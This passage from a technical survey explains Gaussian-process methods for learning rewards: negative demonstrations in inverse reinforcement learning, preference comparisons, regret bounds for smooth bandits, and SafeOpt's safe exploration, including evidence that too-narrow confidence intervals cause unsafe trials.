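Experts spend most of their time in good states. A learner that watches only experts therefore has few data about bad ones, and a smooth GP fills the gap by extrapolation. Lee, Choi and Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Leveraged Gaussian Processes*, add demonstrations by people who deliberately do the wrong thing. Each demonstrator has a proficiency $l$ between −1 and +1, and the covariance between the rewards that two demonstrators pursue is the usual kernel multiplied by

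$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}|l_i - l_j|\right).$$

Between two full experts this factor is 1. Between an expert and someone with proficiency 0.5 it is 0.71, and between an expert and someone with proficiency 0 it is zero, so the latter's behaviour gives no information about the expert's reward. Between an expert and a demonstrator with proficiency −1 it is −1, meaning the demonstrator pursues exactly the opposite of the expert's reward. This one change to the kernel lets the learner combine all the demonstrations in a single estimate, but the designer has to supply the proficiencies.

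Lee and colleagues ran the method on a 32 × 32 objectworld with two colours and replaced 10%, 30% or 50% of the demonstrations with negative ones. The table gives the average expected value difference over eight runs, where lower is better:

| Demonstrations | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPIRL, all positive | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
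| Leveraged GP, 10% negative | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Leveraged GP, 30% negative | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Leveraged GP, 50% negative | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, linear | 18.33 | 15.76 | 15.68 | 14.29 | 13.79 | 13.50 | 13.70 |

A modest share of negative demonstrations usually helps. When 30% are negative, the leveraged GP is at least as good as GPIRL at every sample size, and 160 mixed demonstrations work better than 320 positive ones. When 50% are negative, the results are erratic, and GPIRL does better at four of the seven sizes. Lee and colleagues claim an advantage for negative demonstrations in general, which is more than their results support. Both GP methods do far better than the linear one, so using a nonlinear prior matters much more here than the choice of demonstrations.

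The negative demonstrators were simulations that maximised the exact inverse of the true reward, which a person is unlikely to do. Someone showing a robot how not to carry a vase, for example, would probably drop it but not look for the worst possible place to do so. Failed attempts at the task are a poor substitute because, as Lee and colleagues note, they may still contain some desirable behaviour.

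### Comparisons instead of demonstrations

People can also tell a learner which of two options they prefer. This removes the planning calculation from the inference, because a comparison concerns the options themselves and not the long-run consequences of a move. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, provided the standard GP version. They assume that each option $x$ has a hidden value $f(x)$, put a GP prior on $f$, and take the probability that a person prefers $x$ to $x'$ to be

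$$P(x \succ x') = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(x) - f(x')}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, a person would choose an option worth 2 over one worth 1 about 76% of the time. Qiao and Beling later adapted this likelihood for their preference graphs, replacing $f$ with $Q$ values.

The posterior is no longer exactly a GP, because the answers are choices rather than numbers with normal noise. Chu and Ghahramani find the most probable values of $f$, which is a convex problem for fixed kernel parameters, and approximate the posterior by a normal distribution centred there. They set the length-scales and noise level by maximising the approximate probability of all the answers. The kernel can have a relevance weight for each feature, as in GPIRL. The main calculation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of distinct options, regardless of the number of comparisons.

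People's answers rank the options they have compared. The smoothness prior extends this ranking to new options and connects options that nobody has compared with each other. For example, if one answer ranks $A$ above $B$ and another ranks $C$ above $D$, the answers alone don't relate $A$ to $C$, but the prior does if $A$ and $C$ have similar features.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) applies the idea to robots. A person watches two movements and says which is better, and the GP models the reward of each movement as a function of a few features. In the main example, a robot arm plays a variant of mini-golf with eight targets worth different amounts. The GP needs only the speed and angle of the shot, whereas a linear reward would need several features, such as the distance to each target, to capture every possible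 ranking. The GP assumes that shots with similar speed and angle are about equally good, so each answer also gives information about similar shots.

Comparisons leave the overall level of the reward open, just as actions do. Bıyık and colleagues deal with this by choosing an arbitrary reference point $\bar\Psi$ and fixing its reward at zero, which changes the kernel to

$$k(\Psi,\Psi') = e^{-\theta\|\Psi-\Psi'\|^2} - e^{-\theta\|\Psi-\bar\Psi\|^2-\theta\|\Psi'-\bar\Psi\|^2},$$

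where $\Psi$ and $\Psi'$ are the features of two movements and $\theta$ sets the length-scale. This is an ordinary squared-exponential GP after a noise-free observation of zero at the reference point. Any reward function can satisfy the condition after a shift, so it excludes no preferences. It does make the prior less even-handed, however, since the variance is now zero at the reference point and grows with distance from it.

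Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters a great deal. The method looks for the pair of movements that maximises

$$H(q) - \mathbb{E}_f\big[H(q\,|\,f)\big],$$

where $q$ is the person's answer and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the learner can't predict the answer. The second is small when the person would find the question easy. Two identical movements make a useless question, because the learner can't predict the answer but the person can only toss a coin. Bıyık and colleagues report that their method learned expressive rewards from few questions, both in simulations and in a study with people and a real robot arm. They keep the number of features small for computational reasons.

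All of this assumes that a person has one underlying scale of value and can perceive small differences on it. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) aims to relax both assumptions, with models for options too similar to tell apart and for people who weigh several conflicting goals.

Some recent methods apply GPs to rewards that the learner can measure, at least in total. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) starts from an episode's total reward and estimates each step's contribution, using a neural network that gives each step's reward a mean and a variance. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses policies that take a target reward and a target safety cost as input. One GP predicts the reward that a policy actually collects for given targets, and another predicts the actual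 safety cost. Both GPs are fitted to measured totals, and the smoothness prior extends their predictions to untried targets. The learner then tries successive targets, searching for the highest reward that keeps the safety cost within a set limit.

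## What smoothness guarantees in bandit problems, and at what price

A learner that can measure the reward of whatever it tries still has to decide how many times to try options that may turn out badly. The bandit problem isolates this decision. In each of $T$ rounds, the learner picks an option $x$ and receives a noisy score whose average is $r(x)$. The choice doesn't affect later rounds, so there is nothing to plan. For example, the household robot might choose a motor speed each day and get a rating from its owner in the evening.

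The standard measure of success is the cumulative regret,

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[r(x^*) - r(x_t)\big],$$

where $x^*$ is the best option and $x_t$ is the one chosen in round $t$. Dividing by $T$ gives the average regret. The learner can't compute either number, because it doesn't know $r(x^*)$, but a mathematician can prove a limit that holds for every reward function satisfying some smoothness assumption. A limit on the average regret also limits how far the best option tried so far falls short of the optimum, since the best of the trials is at least as good as their average.

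### A grid and its cost

Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, the rewards lie in the same range, and the reward is Lipschitz with a known constant $L$. The simplest method in Slivkins (2019), *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, is to choose only among $K$ evenly spaced options.

This has two costs. The best option lies within $1/K$ of some grid point, so the best grid point is at most $L/K$ worse, which adds up to $TL/K$ over all rounds. The learner also has to find the best grid point. With $T/K$ tries at each point, its averages have errors of about $\sqrt{K/T}$, and it can't separate points that differ by less than that. Losing this much in every round costs $\sqrt{KT}$, and standard algorithms for $K$ unrelated options do about this well, up to a logarithm. Leaving out constants and logarithms,

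$$R_T \lesssim \frac{TL}{K} + \sqrt{KT}.$$

A finer grid lowers the first term and raises the second. The two terms are equal at $K = L^{2/3}T^{1/3}$, where each is $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $L = 1$ and 1,000 rounds, the learner should use about ten grid points.

With $d$ features, a grid with $m$ values per feature has $m^d$ points. (Here $d$ on its own is the number of features, and $d(x,y)$ is still the distance between two options.) Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu (2011), in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant*, balance the two costs with $m = L^{2/(d+2)}T^{1/(d+2)}$, which gives

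$$R_T \approx L^{d/(d+2)}\, T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}.$$

An average regret of $q$ therefore takes about $L^d/q^{d+2}$ rounds. For $q = 0.1$:

| Features | $L = 1$ | $L = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^3$ | $2 \times 10^3$ |
| 2 | $10^4$ | $4 \times 10^4$ |
| 5 | $10^7$ | $3 \times 10^8$ |
| 10 | $10^{12}$ | $10^{15}$ |

At one rating per second, $10^3$ rounds take 17 minutes and $10^{12}$ take about 32,000 years. These figures show how the required time scales and are not forecasts. For one feature, *Polynomial Cost of Adaptation for X-Armed Bandits* (Hadiji, 2019) gives an upper bound with a constant of 28 and a lower bound with a constant of 0.001. Taken literally, the upper bound guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after 22 million rounds.

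The argument works for any set of options with a metric, not just numbers or lists of numbers. If the number of sets of diameter $q$ needed to cover all the options grows like $q^{-d}$ as $q$ shrinks, then $d$ is the covering dimension, and the same rate holds. Ten features that always vary together along a single curve have a covering dimension of one, so the rate is the same as for a single feature.

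The designer doesn't need a formula for the metric. Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal (2013), in *Bandits and experts in metric spaces*, start with a list of limits on how much rewards may differ between particular pairs of options. The distance between any two options is then the smallest sum of these limits along a chain of listed pairs connecting them. Such a list could be easier to supply than a Lipschitz constant, but the method doesn't include a check that the limits are correct.

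### Why no algorithm can do better in the worst case

No algorithm, even one that adapts its choice of points to the scores, can improve on the fixed grid's rate for every Lipschitz reward. Slivkins proves this with reward functions that equal ½ everywhere except on one small, tent-shaped bump at an unknown location. A bump of height $\Delta$ whose sides rise at rate $L$, the steepest the Lipschitz condition allows, extends only $\Delta/L$ in each direction. Everywhere else, each score is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so scores there don't reveal where the bump is.

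The range from 0 to 1 has room for $K = L/(2\Delta)$ such bumps side by side. To detect a bump, the learner has to distinguish an average reward of $\tfrac12 + \Delta$ from one of $\tfrac12$, which takes about $1/\Delta^2$ tries. Checking every place takes about $K/\Delta^2 = L/(2\Delta^3)$ rounds. If $T$ is well below this, the learner has hardly tried some of the places, and if the bump is in one of them, the learner loses $\Delta$ in nearly every round. The largest bump that can stay hidden is about $(L/T)^{1/3}$ high. Multiplying by $T$ gives a regret of about $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, which matches the grid's regret up to a logarithmic factor.

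A learner cannot gain by trying points on the slope of a bump instead of its centre. Slivkins proves this by converting any algorithm for the continuous range into one for $K$ separate options. When the original algorithm picks a point, the converted one tries the centre of the interval around that point. It passes the resulting score back to the original algorithm with a probability that falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the edge of the interval, and otherwise passes back a fair coin toss. These scores have exactly the right average for the original point, so the original algorithm runs as usual. The converted algorithm collects at least as much reward, and by a known theorem no algorithm for $K$ options can avoid a regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$, so the original algorithm cannot avoid it either.

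The same picture explains why extra features require so many more rounds. With ten features, $L = 1$, and distance measured by the largest difference in any feature, there is room for $5^{10}$, or about ten million, bumps of height 0.1. Trying each one 100 times takes about $10^9$ rounds. This is a thousand times fewer than in the table, which shows how much the ignored constants can matter, but it is still far more questions than a person could answer.

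Kleinberg and colleagues call the reward functions behind these lower bounds contrived, and compare them to a needle in a haystack. Some preferences do look like this. For example, a parent may accept only a narrow range of temperatures for a baby's bath and find all others equally unacceptable. More often, rewards rise gradually toward the best option, and an algorithm can exploit this.

### Zooming in on the good options

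Kleinberg and colleagues' zooming algorithm starts with a single active option and adds others where the scores are promising. Each active option has a confidence radius,

$$\rho_t(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2\log T}{n_t(x) + 1}},$$

where $n_t(x)$ is the number of times the learner has tried $x$ so far. With high probability, the average score of $x$ is within $\rho_t(x)$ of its true reward. The algorithm also treats $\rho_t(x)$ as a distance. An active option "covers" every option within this distance, measured so that $L = 1$, because their rewards differ from that of $x$ by no more than the error in estimating $x$ itself. Trying them separately would be premature.

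In each round, the algorithm applies two rules:

1. If no active option covers some option, activate it.
2. Try the active option with the highest index, which is its average score plus $2\rho_t(x)$.

One radius in the index allows for error in the average score, and the other allows for a better option somewhere in the covered region.

If the options range from 0 to 1, $T = 10{,}000$, and the first active option is 0.3, that option starts with a radius of 4.3 and covers the whole range. After 37 tries, its radius drops below 0.7 and it no longer covers the far end. The algorithm then activates the point 1.0, which has the higher index because its radius starts at 4.3, and tries it repeatedly until the two indices are similar. From then on, the option with the better scores gets more tries, so its radius shrinks faster and new options appear around it, while the option with poor scores keeps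 a wide radius and has few active neighbours.

To prove that this works, suppose every average score is within its radius of the true mean. Some active option $y$ covers the best option $x^*$, so the index of $y$ is at least $r(y) + \rho_t(y)$, which is at least $r(x^*)$. The chosen option $x$ has an index at least as high, but no higher than $r(x) + 3\rho_t(x)$, so its shortfall $\Delta(x) = r(x^*) - r(x)$ is at most $3\rho_t(x)$. The learner therefore tries $x$ at most about $18\log T/\Delta(x)^2$ times. The bound also implies that any two active options are more than a third of the smaller shortfall apart, so a bad region can contain only a few of them.

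Regret now depends on how many options are nearly optimal. Covering the options with a shortfall between $q$ and $2q$ takes some number of sets of diameter $q/3$. The zooming dimension is the smallest $z$ for which this number grows no faster than $q^{-z}$ as $q$ shrinks. The regret is then of order $T^{(z+1)/(z+2)}$, up to logarithms, and the algorithm doesn't need to know $z$.

The zooming dimension is never larger than the covering dimension and is often much smaller. Near a smooth, rounded peak, options with a shortfall of $q$ lie within about $\sqrt q$ of the best one. Covering them takes about $(\sqrt q/q)^d = q^{-d/2}$ sets, so $z = d/2$. Going by the rate alone, reaching an average regret of 0.1 with ten features then takes about $10^7$ rounds instead of $10^{12}$. If the reward is a constant minus the distance to the best option, as with the robot that wants to be near its charging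 dock, the number of sets doesn't depend on $q$, so the zooming dimension is zero and the regret is of order $\sqrt T$. That doesn't make the problem easy, because with ten features this fixed number of sets could be as large as $12^{10}$, or about 60 billion.

Slivkins points out that the analysis uses the Lipschitz condition only for pairs that include the best option. The reward can jump anywhere else, provided that no option's reward falls short of the best reward by more than that option's distance from the best option. The guarantee fails if the reward drops abruptly right beside the optimum. This matters in practice because the best speed or load is often just below a limit.

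### Choosing with a Gaussian process

The zooming algorithm estimates each option from its own scores alone. A GP lets each score inform the estimates of similar options. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyse an algorithm called GP-UCB, where UCB stands for "upper confidence bound". In round $t$ it chooses the option that maximises

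$$\mu_{t-1}(x) + \beta_t\, \sigma_{t-1}(x).$$

Here $\mu_{t-1}$ and $\sigma_{t-1}$ are the posterior mean and standard deviation after $t-1$ scores, and $\sigma$ without a subscript is still the standard deviation of the noise. The first term favours options that look good, and the second those we know little about. Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as $\sqrt{\beta_t}$, but later papers mostly call the whole multiplier $\beta_t$.

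How large should $\beta_t$ be? If the reward is a fixed function with an RKHS norm of at most $B$, the noise-free error bound from the first section is $B$ standard deviations. Noise adds a second part. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, restate a bound that they credit to Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), among others. When the noise level in the GP formulas is the true one, it amounts to

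$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{2 I_{t-1} + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true reward then lies within $\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ of the posterior mean for every option and in every round. The quantity $I_{t-1}$ is the information gain, which measures how much the scores so far have reduced the uncertainty about the reward:

$$I_t = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log\!\left(1 + \frac{\sigma_{i-1}(x_i)^2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

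A try at an uncertain option adds a lot to this sum, and a try at a familiar one adds almost nothing.

The bound is cautious, as the robot's two scores with a noise level of 0.5 show. At the halfway point, the posterior mean was 1.31 and the standard deviation 0.68. The two scores have an information gain of 1.60, so with $B = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta_t$ is 6.0. The bound therefore places the reward at the halfway point between −2.8 and 5.4, a range three times as wide as the usual 95% interval. Srinivas and colleagues' original version is far wider. Its multiplier contains $300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)$ under the square root, where $\gamma_t$ is the largest possible information gain from $t$ tries, and here it would come to more than 200 standard deviations.

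The regret bound follows from the same reasoning as for zooming. If all the intervals are valid, the upper end of the chosen option's interval is at least as high as the best reward. The chosen option therefore falls short by no more than the full width of its interval, $2\beta_t\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. A bad choice is possible only where the learner was uncertain, and making it reduces the uncertainty. Since the total information gain is at most $\gamma_T$, the learner can't remain uncertain about the options it keeps choosing, and

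$$R_T \lesssim \beta_T\sqrt{T\gamma_T}.$$

The kernel affects this bound mainly through $\gamma_T$. With a very smooth kernel, each observation reveals so much about the other options that the learner soon has little left to learn. For the squared-exponential kernel, Srinivas and colleagues show that $\gamma_T$ grows no faster than $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so the regret bound is $\sqrt T$ times a power of $\log T$ for any number of features. They say that this smoothness effectively combats the curse of dimensionality.

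That is true once $T$ is large enough, but the power of the logarithm makes the required $T$ very large when there are many features. If regret is $\sqrt{T(\log T)^{d+1}}$, ignoring constants and $\beta_T$, an average regret of 0.1 takes about 8,000 rounds with one feature. With ten features, it takes about $10^{20}$ rounds, compared with $10^{12}$ under the Lipschitz rate. The GP rate becomes better only when the target is close to 0.01, where it requires about $10^{23}$ rounds and the Lipschitz rate requires about $10^{24}$. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, but the bound gives little support for using a GP with ten features and a human judge.

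The guarantees are weaker for rougher kernels. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu > 1$, the original upper bound on $\gamma_T$ grows like $T^{d(d+1)/(2\nu+d(d+1))}$. If the reward is a draw from the GP, this is slow enough for the average regret to go to zero. If it is a fixed function in the RKHS, $\beta_T$ also grows with the information gain, and the regret bound contains the term $\gamma_T\sqrt T$. With $\nu = 5/2$ and two features, this term grows like $T^{1.05}$, so the bound does not guarantee that the average regret goes to zero. Srinivas and colleagues claim a guarantee in any dimension for both cases, but on their own rates the claim for fixed functions holds only if $2\nu > d(d+1)$. Tighter bounds on $\gamma_T$ would relax this condition.

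They also tested GP-UCB on random functions drawn from the assumed GP, with 1,000 options and 1,000 rounds. Their theory for this case requires a multiplier on the standard deviation that reaches about 6.9 by the final round. They got better results by dividing the square of the multiplier by five, which lowers its final value to about 3.1, but the proof no longer applies. On data from 46 temperature sensors and 357 traffic sensors, GP-UCB did at least as well as popular heuristics that had no regret bound. For both datasets, they estimated the kernel from two-thirds of the data and ran the algorithm on the rest. This gave the GP an unusually good prior, which a learner with a new user would lack because it has no such data.

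### When the reward is only nearly smooth

GP-UCB's intervals are valid only if the reward belongs to the RKHS and its norm is at most $B$. Bogunovic and Krause relax this condition, assuming only that some function $f$ in the RKHS with norm at most $B$ is within $\epsilon$ of the true reward at every option. Relative to $f$, the learner's scores then contain a fixed bias of up to $\epsilon$ which, unlike noise, doesn't average out when the learner tries the same option again.

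They show that the bias can shift the posterior mean by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{t}\,\sigma_t(x)/\sigma$, if the GP again uses the true noise level. Their first algorithm simply widens the intervals by this amount. At an option that the learner has tried in all $t$ rounds, the posterior standard deviation is about $\sigma/\sqrt t$, so the extra width there comes to about $\epsilon$, as one would expect. Elsewhere it can be much larger. The extra regret is at most of order

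$$\epsilon\, T\sqrt{\gamma_T},$$

and they prove that no algorithm can avoid an extra regret of order $\epsilon T$ in general. However long the learner continues, its average regret may never drop much below $\epsilon$.

Bogunovic and Krause's second algorithm, unlike their first, doesn't need to know $\epsilon$. It works in phases, each twice as long as the last. Within a phase, the learner always tries the remaining option with the largest posterior standard deviation, and at the end of the phase it discards every option whose upper limit is below the highest lower limit. Because of the bias, it may discard the best option, but Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly optimal one always remains. The regret bound is the same as before, up to logarithmic factors. If the available options change from round to round, discarding doesn't work well, so they run several copies of the first algorithm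 with different guesses for $\epsilon$ and drop any copy whose rewards are too low for its guess to be right.

This result helps when the reward is continuous but has a sharp corner, because the common kernels can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range as closely as the designer likes if $B$ is large enough. The robot's distance to its dock has no finite norm under the squared-exponential kernel, but the designer can accept a small $\epsilon$ to keep $B$ manageable. If the reward instead drops by $J$ between neighbouring options, every continuous function misses it by at least $J/2$ on one side or the other, so increasing $B$ cannot bring $\epsilon$ below $J/2$. If the owner takes off 5 points when a child is asleep, a model that is continuous across that change has an $\epsilon$ of at least 2.5.

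### When nobody knows how smooth the reward is

Designers rarely know $L$. With a fixed grid, a wrong guess is tolerable because the learner uses $L$ only to choose the spacing. With one feature, guessing eight times too high doubles the regret bound, and guessing eight times too low roughly quadruples it. With ten features, guessing eight times too high multiplies the bound by 5.7, and guessing eight times too low by only about 1.4, because each refinement of the grid adds so many points.

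Adaptive algorithms are more fragile. If the zooming algorithm uses too small an $L$, a mediocre option may appear to cover the best one. The mediocre option's index can then fall below that of a better option elsewhere, so the algorithm stops trying it. Its radius therefore stays wide, and the best option may remain covered and never become active. Hadiji points out more generally that algorithms that take smoothness as an input have, in principle, no guarantee if the reward is rougher than assumed.

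An obvious remedy is to estimate $L$ first. Bubeck and colleagues divide the range into bins, sample every bin equally often, and find the steepest slope between the average rewards of neighbouring bins. They add a margin for noise and use the result to choose the grid for the remaining rounds. These averages could miss steep spikes, so they assume that the slope of the reward function changes at a rate of at most $M$. With $m$ bins per feature, the steepest slope between true bin averages is at most $7M/m$ below $L$.

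The learner doesn't need to know $L$ or $M$, and it eventually achieves the best possible order of regret, but the time this takes depends on $M/L$. If there is one feature and the slope can go from zero to its maximum within a tenth of the range, then $M/L = 10$. With one of the settings Bubeck and colleagues suggest, the bound then applies only after about two billion rounds. They call their result somewhat unsatisfactory and suspect that some of the restrictions come from the method of proof. *Coordinating the Unknown Lipschitz Constant in Multiplayer Bandits* (2026) builds on the same estimator for several learners that choose simultaneously and can collide.

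Locatelli and Carpentier (2018) proved in *Adaptivity to Smoothness in X-armed bandits* that, without an extra assumption of this kind, no algorithm can match at every level of smoothness the cumulative regret it could achieve if it knew the level in advance. To do well on smooth rewards, a learner has to stop exploring early, which leaves gaps where a rougher reward function could have a bump that the learner misses. *Smoothness-Adaptive Contextual Bandits* (2019) proves a similar result for learners that observe a situation before choosing an action.

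Hadiji works out the exact price. He describes smoothness near the best option by an exponent $a$:

$$r(x^*) - r(x) \le L\,|x^* - x|^a.$$

The Lipschitz case is $a = 1$, a rounded peak has $a = 2$, and a sharper spike has $a = 1/2$. The table shows the exponent of $T$ in the worst-case regret. A learner that doesn't know $a$ can match the ideal rate at one value, but its regret then grows faster than the ideal rate at other values.

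| Learner | $a = 1/2$ | $a = 1$ | $a = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows $a$ | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Doesn't know $a$, tuned for 1/2 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't know $a$, tuned for 1 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Doesn't know $a$, tuned for 2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A small increase in the exponent can require many more rounds. At $a = 1/2$, reaching an average regret of 0.1 takes about 10,000 rounds with an exponent of 0.75 and 100,000 with an exponent of 0.80. If only $L$ is unknown, the unavoidable increase in regret is smaller. By Hadiji's lower bound, a learner that is optimal for a constant $\ell$ must have regret about $(L/\ell)^{1/6}$ times the optimum for rewards with a larger constant $L$, which is a factor of two when $L$ is 64 times $\ell$.

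Hadiji's algorithm reaches these rates by starting with a fine grid and making it coarser. The first phase is short, and each later phase is twice as long as the one before and uses half as many grid points. In these later phases, the learner can also repeat a randomly selected choice from an earlier phase. This option performs as well on average as the earlier phase did, so the learner keeps what it gained from the fine grid as the grid becomes coarser.

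Two changes to the problem remove the obstacle. One is to tell the learner the best option's reward, but not its location, so that it can recognise when to stop searching. An owner who rates settings from 1 to 10 and is sure that one deserves a 10 provides this information. The other is to judge the learner only on its final recommendation. Poor choices during exploration then don't count against it, and algorithms can adapt to unknown smoothness with only a logarithmic loss. This second change suits a robot that practises in a test room, but not one that learns in somebody's home.

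### A few terrible choices barely affect the average

All of these guarantees limit total regret over all rounds, so they allow rare disasters. With rewards between 0 and 1, an average regret of 0.1 over 1,000 rounds can mean 900 perfect choices and 100 of the worst possible ones. For the zooming algorithm with $T = 10{,}000$, the proof allows about 165 tries of an option with the lowest possible reward. The bump construction can also be inverted to give a narrow pit of low reward in an otherwise good region. The pit adds almost nothing to the regret unless the learner happens to choose a point inside it, so a learner with excellent average regret may never discover it.

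Rescaling the rewards doesn't solve this. Suppose everyday choices differ by 1 point and a serious accident loses 1,000 points. To fit the rewards between 0 and 1, the designer has to shrink the everyday differences to 0.001. An average regret of 0.1 then allows an accident every ten rounds. With a single feature and $L = 1$ on the new scale, reducing the average to 0.001, or one everyday point, takes about $10^9$ rounds, and even then the bound allows an accident every thousand rounds.

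The selection rules add to the risk. Zooming and GP-UCB both choose the option with the highest upper confidence bound, so they can pick an untried option because it might be excellent, even if it could just as well be catastrophic. They don't use the lower bound, but rules that forbid any unsafe choice must be based on it.

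## Judging untried options by their neighbours

Suppose the robot's owner will accept mediocre motor speeds but never wants the robot to use a dangerous one. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) set out this kind of problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. The designer fixes a safety threshold $h$, and every option the learner tries must have a reward of at least $h$. Because the learner knows almost nothing at the first trial, somebody has to supply at least one option already known to be safe. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from the options supplied and works outwards.

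### The safe radius

Let $\underline{r}_t(x)$ be a lower bound on the reward of option $x$ in round $t$. If the reward is Lipschitz with constant $L$, the reward of another option $x'$ is at least $\underline{r}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x')$. SafeOpt therefore adds $x'$ to the safe set if, for some $x$ already in the set,

$$\underline{r}_t(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h.$$

Each option in the safe set thus vouches for everything within a distance of

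$$\frac{\underline{r}_t(x) - h}{L}.$$

With a lower bound of 1, $h = 0$ and $L = 2$, this safe radius is 0.5. An option 0.4 away has a reward of at least 0.2, so the learner may try it. An option 0.6 away might have a reward of −0.2, so the learner must not try it, even if its true reward is high. If the learner then tries an option at the edge of the radius and finds a lower bound of 1.5 there, it may try options up to 0.75 from that one.

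The steps get shorter near the threshold. Suppose the reward falls linearly towards $h$, at a quarter of the rate that $L$ allows, and the learner measures it without error. Each step then covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so about a tenth of the original distance remains after eight steps. Setting $L$ four times too high therefore requires extra trials but does no harm. Setting it too low can be disastrous: if the true rate in the first example is 4 instead of 2, the reward at the edge of the radius can be −1.

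A learner that follows this rule along a single range of motor speeds can never cross an unsafe stretch, because any radius that reached the far side would also cover the unsafe speeds in between. If the best speed lies beyond such a stretch, the learner won't find it. SafeOpt's guarantees apply only to the best option it can reach safely.

### How SafeOpt picks its next trial

SafeOpt gets its lower bounds from a GP. As in GP-UCB, each interval is the posterior mean plus or minus $\beta_t$ posterior standard deviations. SafeOpt also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so an interval never widens. It then picks the option with the widest interval from two groups in the safe set. The first group contains options that might be the best, because their upper bound is at least as high as every lower bound in the set. The second contains options that might enlarge the set, because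 if their reward were as high as their upper bound, the safe radius would take in at least one new option.

If $L$ is large enough and the intervals are valid for all options and rounds with probability $1-\delta$, then with at least that probability the learner never tries an unsafe option. It also ends up close to the best reachable option if the information gain grows slowly enough for the chosen kernel.

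SafeOpt uses smoothness twice, with a bound on the RKHS norm to make the confidence interval for each option valid and a Lipschitz constant to extend the lower bound to neighbouring options. A variant popular in robotics drops the Lipschitz constant and accepts any option whose own GP lower bound is at least $h$, so its safety depends on the GP alone. Engineers have used SafeOpt and its variants to tune quadrotors, legged robots and deep brain stimulation, where an unsafe trial could destroy a machine or hurt a patient.

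### What happens when the intervals are too narrow

The theoretical value of $\beta_t$ is often so large that the learner can hardly explore. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they knew of had replaced it with a fixed number, usually 2, 3 or 4. This removes the guarantee, and they wanted to know whether it also causes unsafe trials.

They first checked the intervals in isolation. They generated 100 random functions on the range from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10 under a squared-exponential kernel, and drew 10,000 sets of 100 noisy measurements from each. With $\beta = 2$, the intervals failed to contain the whole function for an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 sets. The number of failures varied widely between functions, with a standard deviation of 3,882. By their description, all the measurements came from between 0 and 1, so many of the failures may lie where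 there are no data. There the interval is the prior one, from −2 to 2 if the amplitude is 1, and a function with a norm of 10 can easily leave it.

They then ran SafeOpt itself. For each function, they set $h$ 0.2 standard deviations below the average reward. They took the steepest slope on a fine grid, added 10% and gave the result to the learner as $L$. On one function, $\beta = 2$ led to at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. With the theoretical formula for $\beta_t$ but an RKHS norm of 2.5 instead of the true 10, 1,338 runs had at least one unsafe trial. With the correct norm, none did.

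These are worst cases. Averaged over 100 functions, the failure rates are much lower:

| Intervals used by SafeOpt | Unsafe runs, worst function | Unsafe runs, average | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 2$ | 28.6% | 3.95% | 1.9% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 2.5 (too low) | 13.4% | 0.86% | 3.2% | 88.8% |
| Norm bound 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82.5% |
| Norm bound 20 (too high) | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 76.7% |

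Final performance is the reward of the option the learner estimates to be best, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the true optimum is 100%.

For a designer with a single robot, the worst case matters more than the average, because the designer can't know in advance which kind of function the robot has. The theory guarantees at most 1% unsafe runs for every function, but this guarantee failed badly when the norm bound was too low. With the correct norm, the learner was safe but never got beyond its starting point in nearly a third of the runs. The formula for $\beta_t$ helps to explain why. With an amplitude of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, a single measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the measured option. A norm of 10 then puts the lower bound one point below the estimate, before the formula adds anything for noise. Unless the starting option is well above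 the threshold, its safe radius is zero.

### Why engineers can't supply the norm

SafeOpt is meant for situations in which even one mistake is unacceptable, so a designer can't tune the norm bound by trial and error and has to derive it from prior knowledge. Fiedler and colleagues checked whether any known mathematical description of the RKHS norm would help. Some define the norm through the function's values at finitely many points. These require exact values, which the learner doesn't have, and numerical methods based on them generally give only lower bounds. Others write the norm as a weighted sum or integral over the function's components. They show which functions have large norms, but Fiedler and colleagues know of no practical case in which anyone has used them to turn realistic knowledge into a numerical bound.

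The squared-exponential kernel shows how hard this would be. With one feature, the squared norm is proportional to

$$\int |\hat r(\omega)|^2\, e^{\ell^2\omega^2/2}\, d\omega,$$

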